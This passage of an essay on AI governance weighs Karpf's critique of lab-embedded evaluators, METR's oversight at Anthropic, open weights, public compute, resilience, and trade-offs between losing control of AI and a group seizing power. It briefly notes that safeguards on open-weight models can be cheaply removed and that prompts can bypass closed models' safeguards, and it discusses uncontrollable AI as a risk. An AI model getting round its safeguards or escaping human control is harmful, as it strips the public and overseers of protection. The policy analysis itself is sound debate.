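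The foundation's powers could weaken too. One observer told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made a share sale difficult, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

### Outside auditors and Karpf's objection

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting company heads set the pace or design their own oversight. He believes Amodei is sincerely concerned but puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

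Amodei compares the embedded evaluators he proposes to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose large fines. Without that authority, he says, evaluators who share an office with much better paid engineers may end up applying for engineering jobs there. He expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

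METR's work at Anthropic partly answers him, because METR was willing to criticise the company in public. But METR had no power to release the evidence that Anthropic withheld.

Karpf is less persuasive when he says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already asked for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for government power to block dangerous models, as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. His November proposal would also require embedded evaluators by law. This would give the evaluators the authority Karpf wants, but it would not solve the problem of pay. A government could charge the labs a fee to fund competitive salaries, and require evaluators to wait before joining a company they have inspected.

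### Open weights, public compute and resilience

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to stop a few people from having it to themselves. Outsiders can study the model, and neither its developer nor a government can easily take it away. But being hard to take back makes the model dangerous if it can help an attacker. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that users can cheaply remove safeguards, especially from open-weight models, though closed models are also vulnerable to theft and to prompts that bypass their safeguards.

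Some delay before open models catch up in hacking skills can be useful because it gives companies with early access to the best closed models time to fix their software. The same delay would help less with biological weapons. Amodei notes that attackers using such weapons have a strong advantage over defenders, and nobody can vaccinate a population as quickly as a company can update a program.

Public compute would let universities and government institutes check the labs' claims without relying on the labs' goodwill, but it is unlikely to create another frontier lab. The UK's Isambard-AI, one of the largest public machines for AI research, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which provide a tiny fraction of the computing power that Google's chip programme adds in a quarter. A few thousand chips are still enough to examine open models and test safety methods.

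In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more emphasis on society's ability to withstand harm. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on a few labs keeping control of them. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. It could mean faster software repairs, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and backup systems for hospitals and power grids.

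The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* likewise favours resilience over extraordinary restrictions on what companies can release, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. Resilience is useful whether there is one lab or twenty. The case for it is strongest for attacks that a society can detect and recover from, and much weaker for a coup or an AI that people can no longer control.

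### Disagreements about facts and values

The most important factual disagreement is about how fast one lab's lead could grow. If labs stay close in capability, they can check one another. But if automated research turns a lead of a few months into an overwhelming advantage, competition may still produce a single dominant lab, and who controls that lab would matter more than how many labs exist today.

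Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to doing open-ended research by itself. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic concerns well-specified tasks. Both findings can be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal before it can write a good paper alone. Repeating both kinds of test on new models would help resolve the disagreement.

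Even if everyone accepted the same probabilities, people would still disagree about how bad each outcome is. Suppose that with several labs there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI and a 2% chance that a small group uses it to seize power, and that merging the labs would change these chances to 6% and 5%. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should favour the merger, because the total falls from 12% to 11%. Someone who considers a seizure of power twice as bad should oppose it, because the weighted total rises from 14 to 16. Many people would instead consider loss of control worse, since humans might eventually overthrow a dictatorship but could not recover from extinction.

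People also disagree about whom to trust with the technology. A US government project would answer to voters, but only American ones, and a future president might misuse it. A company's founders might be more careful than that president, but voters could not remove them.
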